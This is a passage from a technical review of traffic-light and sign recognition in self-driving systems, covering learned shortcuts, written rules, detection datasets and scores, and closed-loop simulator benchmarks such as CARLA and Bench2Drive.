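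Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the problem is still unsolved. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained their planner to imitate a program that pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear. The planner learned to use the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear. Once the researchers turned the car about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner planned to drive at normal speed, even with oncoming traffic.

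*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, calls causal confusion a "standing hazard" because each known form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. In the design it studies, copying an input solves the training task exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real camera images to test what six driving models respond to. They erased a pedestrian near the car's path from one copy of each image and gave another copy night-style lighting. Erasing the pedestrian changed the planned path more than the lighting did in only 4% to 23% of scenes. The car was standing still in many of these scenes, so they repeated them at higher input speeds. In 787 cases, the path planned with the pedestrian erased would have passed within a metre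 of where the pedestrian had been. When the pedestrian was left in the image, the plan showed genuine avoidance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). The models produced single plans and never drove, so some might have reacted later. Researchers could test responses to traffic signals in the same way, by changing only the colour of the lamp and checking whether the plan changes.

Some newer systems use language models that state their reasoning before choosing an action. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) hid either the object that caused an accident or an irrelevant one. The models changed their decisions about equally often either way, whereas people changed theirs only when the real cause was hidden. A sensible explanation for stopping is therefore weak evidence that the car has detected the red light.

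### How written rules fail

A programmer can avoid learned shortcuts by writing the rule directly. The rule "Stop when the signal for this movement is red" doesn't depend on the car ahead. But written rules have their own weaknesses.

The programmer may not have written a rule for every combination of signals. If software can read a signal head as red, yellow, green, dark or unreadable, two heads for the same movement have 25 possible combinations and three have 125. A programmer is unlikely to write a separate rule for each, so a default covers the rest. Defaults for a missing signal can differ. Google's 2011 software treated an expected light that it couldn't find as yellow, which made the car slow down. In the benchmark by Zou and colleagues, a car can drive on if its movement has no linked signal.

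Two rules can also conflict. Suppose a crew puts folding stop signs at a junction where the signals have lost power, and the power returns before anyone collects the signs. The car now faces a green light and a stop sign. Unless the programmer has ranked the two rules, the car's response may depend on which one the program checks first. An officer who waves traffic through a red light creates another conflict, and a program that always ranks the signal first will wrongly keep the car stopped.

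The software may also apply a correct rule to the wrong device. For example, it may correctly detect a green light and send the car forward when that light controls the next lane. Engineers could check the rule without finding the fault, because the mistake happened earlier, when the software matched the light to the lane.

Written code is still useful because engineers can read it, work out why the car stopped and correct the rule for every junction at once. It can also outperform a trained network. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced the learned planner in a driving system called UniAD with sixteen textbook planners, without changing how the system detected its surroundings. Nine scored higher than the learned planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The test shows that written code can steer well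 around other cars, but it used the HUGSIM simulator, which has no traffic-light states, so it doesn't show whether written code can handle unfamiliar signals.

### Why a new stop sign is easier than a new signal

When a camera reports a device that isn't on the map, the car has to decide whether to stop. Let p be the probability that the device is real and requires this car to stop. Let C_miss be the cost of ignoring such a device, and C_false the cost of stopping for nothing. Ignoring the report has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Stopping is the better choice when

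p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The car should stop whenever p is above about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, or above about 9% if a miss is only ten times as bad. These ratios and the rates below are illustrative.

The probability p depends on how rare unmapped devices are. Suppose one in 10,000 approaches to a junction has an unmapped device, and the detector finds 90% of them. Over a million approaches, it would find 90 of the 100 unmapped devices. The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector reports an unmapped device on an approach that doesn't have one.

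| False-alarm rate (illustrative) | True alarms per million approaches | False alarms per million approaches | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about eleven in twelve alarms would be false, and a car that approached 200 junctions a day would stop needlessly about once every five days. At 0.001%, it would do so about once every 500 days.

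If 8% of alarms are true, stopping makes sense only if a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a needless stop. If 90% are true, the car should stop under any reasonable estimate of how bad each error is.

A stop-sign detector has a better chance of reaching the lower false-alarm rate. It can check the colour and the word as well as the fixed outline, and the sign stays the same throughout the approach, so the software can compare many images before it decides. Pictures of stop signs in advertisements, signs on the back of a works lorry and real signs that face a parallel road, among other things, raise the false-alarm rate.

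Traffic signals are harder than stop signs to distinguish from their surroundings. At night, a distant red lamp can resemble a tail light or a shop sign, and the housing around it may be hard to see. A real signal also counts as a false alarm if it controls another lane. It helps that signals often hang above the road, that several heads may show the same colour, and that the lamps change in a regular order. But a car may reach the junction before it sees the lamp change.

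A needless stop can also cause more delay at a signal. A car that stops for a nonexistent stop sign can continue when the way is clear, but one that stops for a nonexistent red light may wait for a green that never comes. But missing a real signal can be especially dangerous, because drivers with a green light don't expect cross traffic, and that is a reason to stop on weaker evidence. These risks therefore don't clearly justify trusting sign detections more than signal detections. The stronger reason to do so is that a stop-sign detector can probably achieve far fewer false alarms.

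This explanation fits Google's 2014 account, but without the company's false-alarm rates it remains a reconstruction.

### Maps, no maps or both

Supporters of prior maps want people to settle the hardest questions, such as which signal controls which lane, before the drive. A car using such a map should perform well at familiar signals and be cautious at unlit ones, but it may handle a new signal poorly until somebody updates the map. Supporters accept this weakness because new signals are rare and one update reaches the whole fleet.

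Supporters of learning without maps reply that programmers and mapmakers can't prepare for every situation. Codevilla and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network can learn from large fleets of human-driven cars without a fixed list of object types. The British company Wayve trains a network to turn sensor data, mainly from cameras, into driving commands without high-definition maps or hand-coded rules. In 2025 it tested its cars in more than 500 cities without programming them for each one. Uber launched robotaxis with Wayve's technology in London in September 2026.

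On this view, mistakes should depend on how unusual a signal looks, not how recently it was installed. This advantage is much smaller if the network has learned to follow the car ahead instead of reading the lamp. Driving in many cities shows that a system can cope with varied roads, but not how often it runs red lights. An unlit signal may also be harder to detect without a map, because it is difficult to see at night and the car has no record that it should be there.

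Supporters of a combined design would use the map as evidence without letting it rule out signals it doesn't show. Barnes and colleagues proposed something similar in 2015, as did the Autoware developer who wanted the detector to search the whole image. In the illustrative example, the detector reports 90% of real devices and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of empty approaches, so a detection multiplies the odds of a real device by 900. Where the map shows no signal, the odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 0.09:1, which is the 8% probability in the table. If the camera also finds a fresh stop line, and such lines are ten times as common on approaches with a new signal as on those without one, the probability rises to about 47%, assuming the two clues are independent.

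Developers can also add explicit recognition to a network that plans directly from camera images. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds it to a system called VAD. In one example, the original VAD had a route command to go straight and planned to move forward at a red light, while the modified version stayed nearly stopped. The paper selected its examples, so they don't show how often either version fails. Codevilla and colleagues also warned that a system which relies on explicit detection can't recover when the detector misses a light.

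A combined system should stop for a new signal when the visual evidence is strong, find a moved signal outside its old search area, and slow for a dark one because the map shows that a signal belongs there. It will do this well only if engineers give the map enough weight to keep the false alarms from returning, but not so much that the car again ignores new signals.

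## Experiments on recorded images of lights and signs

Researchers can test a recogniser on unfamiliar roads by giving it pictures of them. They record drives with a camera car, draw a box around each light or sign, label what it shows and compare the recogniser's answers with the labels. Such a test can cover thousands of junctions without putting anyone at risk, and other teams can repeat it on the same images. How well the test predicts behaviour at a new or altered junction depends on what the images contain.

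### What the collections of traffic lights contain

The number of images in a collection is a poor guide to its variety. LaRa, one of the first public collections, has 11,179 images, all from a drive of about nine minutes in Paris, as Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues note in their survey *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). Many of them must show the same lights from slightly different distances.

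The table lists ATLAS and three larger collections. Polley, Polley and colleagues released ATLAS with *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (2025) to fill gaps in the other three.

| Collection | Country | Images | Labelled lights | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | United States | 43,007 | 119,231 | No rain, no right arrows, no unlit lights |
| Bosch | United States | 13,427 | 24,242 | Hardly any rain, few kinds of arrow |
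| DriveU | Germany | 40,979 | 292,245 | No rain, no combined straight-and-right arrows |
| ATLAS | Germany | 33,044 | 72,998 | One city |

LISA includes daytime and nighttime drives. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) gives their location as San Diego, but Pavlitska and colleagues name San Francisco, Berkeley and Chicago. DriveU covers eleven German cities and has the most detailed labels. For each light, annotators recorded details such as the number of lamps, whether the housing was vertical or horizontal, and whether the light was relevant to the car.

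None of the four collections labels flashing lights, and some arrows are extremely rare. Dataset Ninja, a site that republishes datasets, counts 5,207 plain green lights and 1,092 red left arrows in Bosch's training images, but only five red right arrows. Two other kinds of arrow appear once each. Heidelberg University warns on its page for the Bosch collection that the data was never meant to cover all cases or for use in a production system.

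*Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* describes a network trained partly on 5,000 video clips from four large Chinese cities, with more than 500,000 labelled lights. For *An Indian Roads Dataset for Supported and Suspended Traffic Lights Detection* (2022), researchers filmed with a mobile phone in Chandigarh, where lights stand on posts, and in New Delhi, where they hang over the road, so that one dataset would contain both arrangements.

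Some labels in driving datasets are wrong or missing. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of these datasets, shows a red arrow that annotators missed and a light whose label changes from one image to the next. Polley and colleagues found many unlabelled lights in the LISA dataset. If a network correctly finds one of these lights, the test counts the detection as a false alarm.

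### How a detector gets its score

Most of these experiments measure mean average precision (mAP). A detector assigns a confidence to each detection. If researchers accept only the most confident detections, precision is usually high and the detection rate low. Accepting nearly all detections has the opposite effect. Average precision summarises precision across this range for one kind of light, and mAP is the mean over all kinds. A perfect detector scores 1. Each kind has equal weight, so a rare arrow affects the score as much as a plain green light.

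The detector must also place its box accurately. In the common version, mAP50, the area that the detector's box shares with the labelled box must be at least half of the area that the two cover together. If both boxes are w pixels wide and one lies s pixels to the side of the other, the shared fraction is

(w − s) / (w + s)

The median light in Bosch's training images is about 8.6 pixels wide. If the detector's box is off by three pixels, the shared fraction is 48%, so the detection doesn't count as correct, even though a car could probably still read the colour from that box.

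A low mAP doesn't mean that a car would run a correspondingly high share of red lights. In *TLD-READY*, the best detector scored 0.61 on DriveU when it had to identify both colour and arrow, and 0.72 when the researchers ignored the arrows.

The results in TLD-READY also suggest that detectors recognise unlit lights very poorly. The lights in Bosch's test images are labelled red, yellow, green or off. One detector had a mean score of 0.62 over all four labels but 0.83 over the three colours, so its score for unlit lights must have been close to zero (4 × 0.62 − 3 × 0.83 ≈ 0). The other five detectors in the comparison show the same pattern.

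The labels may partly explain this. LED lamps pulse too quickly for people to notice, but a camera can capture one while it is unlit. Bosch's annotators labelled such lights "off", whatever colour a driver would have seen. A network trained on these images learns that "off" often describes a working signal.

In Germany, a light labelled as unlit may be working normally. Polley and colleagues describe on-demand signals there that have only two lamps, neither of them green, and can be off in normal use. An unlit light may therefore be a lamp between pulses, an on-demand signal at rest or a signal without power, so the car can't decide what to do just from recognising that the light is unlit.

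### Moving a detector to another city

TLD-READY trained separate detectors on LISA, Bosch, DriveU and a private collection from Karlsruhe. On LISA and Bosch, most detectors scored up to 0.95 on images set aside from the original training set. On test images not used during development, the best score was about 0.65. The Bosch test images come from a separate recording in the same region, so a detector's score can drop substantially even when the training and test images come from the same area.

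The best detectors scored 0.99 on the private collection. Its test set was small, and its lights were close to the car, so they appeared large in the images. The high score may reflect easy images as much as good detectors.

The team then tested a detector trained on DriveU during ten drives through Karlsruhe. It identified the colour correctly almost every time. Most misread arrows were far away, but the detector also reported many lights where there were none. Its fixed list of classes didn't include a combined straight-and-right arrow, so it labelled such lights as another class, such as a plain circle.

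To measure the problem, the researchers labelled 9,600 images from Karlsruhe. They kept 600 of these, from a separate drive in a different season, for testing. The unmodified detector scored 0.28 on the test images. After further training on the Karlsruhe images, it scored 0.96.

Polley and colleagues, some of whom had worked on TLD-READY, then built ATLAS with the same research car. They used three cameras with different fields of view, because German signals often stand close to the stop line and drop out of a standard camera's view as the car approaches. Their earlier detectors had done much worse in rain, so they included 2,776 rainy images.

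The table compares the main results. YOLOv8x and YOLO11x are two versions of a widely used family of detectors.

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | DriveU | DriveU | 0.61 |
| YOLOv8x | DriveU | Karlsruhe road trial | 0.28 |
| YOLOv8x | DriveU, then Karlsruhe | Karlsruhe road trial | 0.96 |
| YOLOv8x | DriveU | ATLAS | 0.53 |
| YOLO11x | DriveU | DriveU | 0.64 |
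| YOLO11x | DriveU | ATLAS | 0.53 |
| YOLO11x | DriveU and ATLAS | ATLAS | 0.72 |

These results support the idea that detectors get worse on unfamiliar roads, even within one country, but they don't reliably show by how much. YOLOv8x, trained on the same collection, scored 0.28 on one set of images from Karlsruhe and 0.53 on another. The choice of test images must account for much of that gap. Neither set is a random sample of a day's driving. Polley and colleagues deliberately added images on which their detector had made mistakes, which makes ATLAS harder than an ordinary drive.

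The recovery to 0.96 is encouraging for a company that plans to serve one city, because a few thousand local images may be enough. It is weaker evidence of how well the detector would handle a new kind of signal, because the training and test drives took place in the same city and the training images may have included many of the test junctions.

Adding training data can also improve a model on one dataset while making it worse on another. When Polley and colleagues added ATLAS to the training images, YOLOv8x's score rose from 0.53 to 0.70 on ATLAS but fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on DriveU. This doesn't always happen, since YOLO11x improved on both.

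### A good drive with a good map

Polley and colleagues also tested their system during 230 minutes of automated driving in Karlsruhe, and the safety driver never had to correct its response to a traffic light. The researchers labelled the first ten minutes image by image. Within 120 metres of the junction, the system reported the correct state 99.33% of the time. The remaining errors came from short delays after a light changed, which the system took 184 milliseconds on average to register.

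The system did far better than one would expect from a detector score of 0.72. It combined up to nine recent detections of each light, so one bad image rarely mattered. It also used a prior map to group lights that always show the same state, and relied on the clearest light in each group. A mistake about an arrow mattered less because the map already recorded which arrow to expect.

But the good result depends on that map. The software projects a line from the camera through each detected light and accepts the detection only if the line passes within two metres of a mapped light. It would therefore ignore a new signal several metres from any mapped one, however well the network detected it. If a crew moved a mapped signal three metres, the software would normally reject that detection too. It would then treat the signal's state as unknown, which the planner converts to red, so the car would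 stop. Google's car in 2011 would have responded to both changes in much the same way. The test drive included no reported case of a new or moved signal.

### Reading relevance without a map

TLD-READY tried to use the arrows painted on the road to work out which light applies to the car. A network finds the arrows, and a smaller program uses their position, size and type to identify the ones in the car's own lane. The software then matches those arrows with the lights. A right arrow on the road goes with a right-arrow light or, if there isn't one, with a round light. When traffic hides the arrows, the software uses the ones it found a moment earlier.

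In test images from DriveU, the program judged relevance correctly for 96% of the arrows that the network had found. This figure doesn't cover lights, or the roughly 10% of arrows that the network missed in single images. In the Karlsruhe trial, the network still found arrows reliably, but the program's judgements weren't good enough to use. The program works partly from pixel positions, so a different camera or mounting height may have made its judgements worse. Temporary signals are also a problem, since roadworks can cover the painted arrows or send traffic across them.

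Zou and colleagues later ran TLD-READY on their four-manoeuvre benchmark. It was correct 91.9% of the time, but its false-go rate (the share of "stop" cases it labelled "go") was 30.2%, compared with 13.7% for their own network. Two other methods, which first reconstruct the lanes and then link each one to a signal, had false-go rates of 52% and 57%.

Judging by the published error rates, a program that always answered "go" would be right about 76% of the time, so an overall score of 91.9% is less impressive than it looks. The comparison also isn't entirely even, because Zou and colleagues trained their network for this exact task but had to convert the other methods' output. When those methods found no evidence for a particular direction, they used the general signal for the approach, so a green light for traffic going straight could appear to permit a left turn.

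Simpler rules fail in similar ways. The system in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* reports the colour that most visible lights show, or red if there is no clear majority. At a junction with three round green lights and one red left arrow, it would report green to a car waiting to turn left.

*Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first relevance labels for American lights. A left-turn arrow, for example, counts as irrelevant if the driver is in another lane. The researchers used the labels to penalize the detector more heavily in training for errors on relevant lights. TLD-READY notes that this helps a detector find relevant lights but doesn't enable it to tell them from irrelevant ones.

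*Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* (2025) still uses a map, but a much simpler one. Its network uses several camera images and a standard-definition map to estimate the lanes, detect lights and signs, and link them to one another as the car drives. Because the network detects lights itself, a newly installed one doesn't need its own map entry. The network must still link it to the right lane, the step that caused the high false-go rates in Zou and colleagues' comparison.

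### Recognising single lamps

A detector that learns whole signal heads needs examples of many arrangements. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* summarises a 2024 proposal by Chen and Lin to recognise each lamp separately instead. A horizontal signal then contains the same red, yellow and green lamps as a vertical one, and a five-lamp head needs no class of its own. The network can no longer infer the lit lamp's colour from its position.

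This should help most with new layouts of familiar lamps, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar symbols, such as the white bar on a tram signal. Software that looks only for lit lamps also can't detect a dark signal, and it loses some of the evidence from the housing that helps distinguish a red signal from a tail light.

Colour can cause errors even when the software has found the right lamp. On a hue scale from 0 to 180, the colour rule in *AnchorReasoning* accepts 0 to 25 as red and 20 to 50 as yellow, so a hue of 22 fits both. This overlap may help explain why yellow caused most of the rule's errors. On one set of 5,300 lights, the rule identified more than 99% of the reds and more than 99% of the greens. Yellow lights are also rare in the training data for many networks. In Bosch's training images, only 444 of the 10,756 lights are plain yellow.

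### Flashing lights

Recognising a flashing light takes more than one image. *aUToLights* (2023) describes a Canadian system that had to recognise Michigan's flashing yellow arrow for left turns. Its detector learned to recognise the signal both with the arrow lit and with every lamp off. A second program tracked the signal over time so that the system would report one continuous flashing arrow instead of a light that kept disappearing.

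In the test images, the researchers gave the lit and unlit phases of a flashing signal the same label. They assumed that a signal with every lamp off was between flashes, because this type is never dark otherwise in normal operation, but that assumption fails in a power cut. Because the test images contained no signals labelled as dark, the test couldn't show whether the system would distinguish a dead signal from a flashing one.

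*FlashLightNet* (2025) classifies traffic lights into five states: steady red, yellow and green, and flashing red and yellow. One network finds the lights, another extracts their visual features, and a third uses information retained from earlier images to determine whether the light is flashing. The detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 99.2%, and the full classifier had an F1 score of 96%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high.

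The result shows that software can distinguish flashing from steady lights fast enough to be useful. But the researchers recorded their real images in and around one town, Starkville, Mississippi, and generated the rest in a simulator. Their five classes didn't include flashing arrows. So although the work is good evidence for the method, it only weakly indicates how well the method would work in another city.

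Many other systems combine several images to remove flicker, but this can also remove flashing. Polley and colleagues' software combines recent detections by voting to determine each light's state. Its possible states don't include "flashing red", so it would probably report a flashing red light as steady red, and the car would keep waiting. The recogniser in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* uses a vote over three images and gives "no detection" a weight of zero. If a red lamp is lit in one image and the software detects nothing in the other two, it reports red.

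### Near-perfect scores on traffic signs

Neural networks have achieved near-perfect scores on GTSRB, the German sign collection, which includes a red octagonal stop sign much like the one in the United States. These scores support part of Google's 2014 claim, namely that software can usually read a stop sign after locating it.

Each image in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a close crop around one sign, so the network never has to search a street, reject an advertisement or identify a sign that faces another road. GTSRB results therefore don't show that a car will find the sign. The same classifier could score much lower on whole street images.

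A classifier with a fixed set of classes also can't correctly identify kinds of signs outside that set. Suppose it correctly identifies 99.5% of familiar signs, but 10% of the signs on a new road are of kinds it never learned. Its accuracy on that road is at most 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 89.6%. Accuracy could be even lower, since familiar signs may also look different there, as Zhao, Qi and their co-workers found when they compared regions.

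A system can also do well because its test images come from the same process as its training images. In the work reported in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, researchers made 4,388 images of five kinds of sign by pasting sign icons onto backgrounds from a driving simulator. They trained three detectors on 80% of the images and used the rest for development and testing. All three detectors had F1 scores above 99%. Because the test images used the same icons and the same kind of background as the training images, the test was a reasonable check of how well the detectors would work in the simulator, but not on a street.

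The same system could read a sign correctly and still give the car the wrong instruction, because its published design includes no check on which road a sign faces. If it finds several signs, it ranks them in a fixed order, with stop signs first, then yield signs, then speed limits from lowest to highest. On a fast road beside a service road, it could read the service road's limit of 30 and tell the car to slow down. A stop sign on a side street could cause a similar mistake.

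Much recent work on signs deals with poor images. Some detectors brighten dark scenes or adapt to fog and blur, and others combine successive images in case something briefly blocks the view. These methods help when a familiar sign is hard to see, but they can't determine what an unfamiliar sign means or whether a temporary sign overrides the permanent one next to it.

In their survey of road infrastructure, Zhao and colleagues count temporary signs, cones and lane-closure boards as infrastructure only when they change the road layout, the space open to cars or the traffic rules. Roadworks therefore test whether a system can work out how objects relate, as well as recognize them. Zhao and colleagues find current benchmarks weak on relationships between objects, consistency over time and usefulness for planning.

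### Vision-language models at a junction

A vision-language model is a large neural network that takes images and text as input and responds in text. These models are trained on far more varied images than any traffic-light dataset contains, and they can often explain traffic rules. This makes them attractive for unfamiliar junctions, where a detector with a fixed list of classes may have no class that fits.

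Zou and colleagues tested whether such models can match signals to the movements they control. They gave single images from a front camera to three openly available models that had no special training for the task. For each of the four manoeuvres, the models had to give the colour of the relevant signal and whether it allowed the car to proceed. The table compares the models with Zou and colleagues' much smaller network and with a program that always answers "go". The program's score follows from the published error rates.

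| System | Colour correct | Go or stop correct | Whole image correct | False-go rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 59.1% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 27.5% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 46.5% | 67.0% | 1.0% | 36.0% | 32.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (30 billion) | 54.4% | 62.5% | 0% | 1.3% | 48.8% |
| Zou and colleagues (50 million) | 90.2% | 93.6% | 80.3% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
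| Always "go" | – | about 76% | – | 100% | 0% |

Qwen barely beat the program that always answered "go", and the other two models did worse. Nemotron rarely gave a dangerous answer, but only because it answered "stop" so often. It would have stopped the car from making almost half of the permitted movements.

The scores for whole images are low partly because of the answer format. An image counts as correct only if all eight answers are right, including "none" for any direction without its own signal. A model that gave the colour of the main signal instead would get the whole image wrong, even if its decision to go was correct. The format doesn't explain the false-go rates, which depend only on whether the model answered "go" or "stop".

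After extra training on the benchmark, three other models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, answered "go" or "stop" correctly 90% to 91% of the time. Their false-go rates were still 26% to 28%, about twice that of the small network. The extra training greatly improved overall accuracy, so a lack of training on the task explains part of the poor result. The remaining errors suggest that linking a small light to the right movement is difficult even for models trained on the answer format.

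The test didn't include the largest commercial models, which may do better. It covered ordinary signalled junctions and excluded images that were too ambiguous to label, so it didn't test the situations where a model's broad knowledge might help most, such as a handwritten detour sign or a police officer overruling a red light.

### Which errors would matter on the road

Most image tests score each picture separately, although a car gets many chances to detect the same light, as Google's did in 2011. Polley and colleagues' system first detected distant lights about 170 metres away on average. If a car covered that distance at 50 kilometres per hour, a camera taking 20 images a second would record about 245 images, so occasional random misses would matter little.

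But a detector could also reach 99% by finding 99 out of 100 lights in every image that shows them and never finding the hundredth. If that light has an unusual housing or stands in an unexpected place, taking more images of it won't help. The average over single images is the same whether the misses are spread across all the lights or confined to one. Researchers can tell these cases apart by counting the lights that the detector misses throughout an approach. This requires recordings with labels that identify the same light from image to image. DriveU has such labels, so it could support this test.

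A test can measure only the distinctions recorded in its labels. Waymo's public dataset of recorded traffic movements has eight signal states, including flashing red and flashing yellow. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) describes a method for correcting and completing these records. The method keeps a red arrow only in a dedicated left-turn lane and records other reds as round. A red right-turn arrow would therefore become a round red, which in most of the United States permits a right turn after stopping. A system that matched the corrected label could make an illegal turn.

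The usual scores also give dangerous and harmless errors the same weight. On Zou and colleagues' benchmark, TLD-READY was right 91.9% of the time and ViT-B/16, a general-purpose image network, 90.5%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose TLD-READY. But out of 1,000 decisions, TLD-READY would wrongly output "go" about 72 times and "stop" about 9 times, while ViT-B/16 would wrongly output "go" about 38 times and "stop" about 56 times.

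If a false "go" is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false "stop", the network with the lower accuracy is the better choice. On a busy road, running a red light is surely more than 1.4 times as bad as stopping needlessly, but the images don't show how much worse each error would be. A false "go" may be harmless if the car is still 100 metres away and corrects itself in the next image, or if it is waiting behind a lorry, but the same error at the stop line could send it into crossing traffic.

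## Experiments in simulated traffic

A closed-loop test can show whether a car would have stopped, which a recorded drive can't do because it continues in the same way whatever the software decides. The simulator draws what the car's cameras would see, the driving software chooses how to steer and brake, and the simulator moves the car and draws the next view. If the software brakes too late for a red light, the car ends up in the junction and the software has to deal with cross traffic.

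Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator with its own towns and a public ranking of driving systems.

### Scoring a red-light violation

The testing tool described in *DynNPC* (2024) reports a violation when the centre of the car reaches the stop line at any speed above zero while the signal is red. It takes the signal's true colour from the simulator's settings and the stop line's position from the map.

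CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor P. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of violations of kind j and cⱼ is their weight. The weight is 0.40 for running a red light, 0.25 for running a stop sign and 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian.

A car that completes the route but runs one red light scores 100 / 1.4, or about 71, while one that obeys every rule but stops for good at a signal halfway along the route scores 50. A false "stop" that never ends therefore lowers the score more than a false "go", unless the false "go" also causes a crash.

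Under the older rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each red-light violation multiplied the score by 0.70 and each stop-sign violation by 0.80. CARLA replaced these rules in March 2025 because entrants had found that they could score more by ending a drive early. For example, a car that ran one red light in every tenth of the route would score about 10 under the old rules if it stopped after three tenths, but about 3 if it finished. Under the new rules, it would score about 14 for stopping there and 20 for finishing.

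Many papers still use the old multipliers, including those that report results on Bench2Drive, a popular set of 220 short CARLA routes. Even on Bench2Drive, scores depend on how the test treats slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the example of Hydra-NeXt, a system that scores 65.9 under one protocol and 73.9 under the other.

### Familiar routes, longer routes and altered scenes

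The best systems now score very well on Bench2Drive. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (*LEAD*, 2025) trained TransFuser v6 on simulated drives, and it scored 95 out of 100. But Bench2Drive routes are only about 150 metres long. In a controlled comparison, an earlier version of the network scored 89 on Bench2Drive and 42 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about two kilometres long.

Route length alone can lower a score. Under the old rules, a car that ran one red light every two kilometres and made no other mistakes would average about 98 on 150-metre routes and 70 on two-kilometre routes.

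Nguyen and colleagues also found a fault in how these networks learn. The networks imitate a program that receives perfect information from the simulator. That program could stop for a traffic light outside the network's camera view, so the network had to copy a stop with no visible cause. After Nguyen and colleagues limited the program to lights that the camera could see and made several similar changes, the score on the longer routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1.

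Bench2Drive is also a weak test of unfamiliar roads. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes it as closer to a training benchmark because the systems have already encountered its towns in training. The paper reports a score of 87 for its own system, which completed only 72% of the routes without a violation.

An overall score can also hide weak performance at signs. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists a system called MindDrive with an overall score of 78 on Bench2Drive. Its score for traffic signs is 58, compared with 76 for overtaking.

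Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes in a large CARLA town for *Fail2Drive*, to better test how driving systems handle unfamiliar scenes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that standard CARLA scenes lack, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The table gives driving scores for five of the seven systems they tested, and the share of routes each completed without a violation.

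| System | Bench2Drive score | Score, familiar scenes | Score, altered scenes | No violation, familiar | No violation, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | 77.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0% | 58.0% |

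Orion scored almost 25 points lower on the unaltered scenes than on Bench2Drive, while TransFuser++ scored only one point lower. The new routes and town may explain much of Orion's drop. Every system then did worse on the altered scenes. PlanT 2.0 doesn't rely on cameras, so poor image recognition can't explain its decline.

The systems handled altered stop signs much better. When the researchers covered signs with textures such as snow or stickers, three of the four strongest systems drove as before. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenes because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA recorded as a violation. These results support Google's view that stop signs are fairly easy to recognise. Gerstenecker and colleagues report no separate result for a signal that was new, moved or dark.

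### Adding recognition to language-model drivers

Some experimental driving systems use a large language model to turn camera images and written directions into a planned path. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* tested two of them, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in eight towns in the CARLA simulator. The researchers added one detector for traffic lights and another for signs, without changing the driving model. The model received the detectors' results as short sentences, such as "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!"

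The table shows average results over three repetitions. Lower numbers of violations are better.

| System | Detectors added | Driving score | Red-light violations | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | None | 40.4 | 5.86 | 0.37 |
| LMDrive | Lights | 46.1 | 5.11 | 0.36 |
| LMDrive | Signs | 43.4 | 5.78 | 0.07 |
| LMDrive | Both | 42.6 | 4.22 | 0.07 |
| BEVDriver | None | 44.7 | 3.74 | 0.74 |
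| BEVDriver | Lights | 48.7 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| BEVDriver | Signs | 46.4 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
| BEVDriver | Both | 48.1 | 1.65 | 0.49 |

Both systems are end-to-end: they go from sensor data to a driving plan without a separate step for reading signals. They received images of the lights, but obeyed the lights more often when they were also given a sentence stating the colour. Training a network to drive therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to read small lamps and act on them. A separate detector can partly make up for this.

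The light detector raised LMDrive's score only from 40.4 to 42.5 when the software did not take votes among the visible lights and over successive images.

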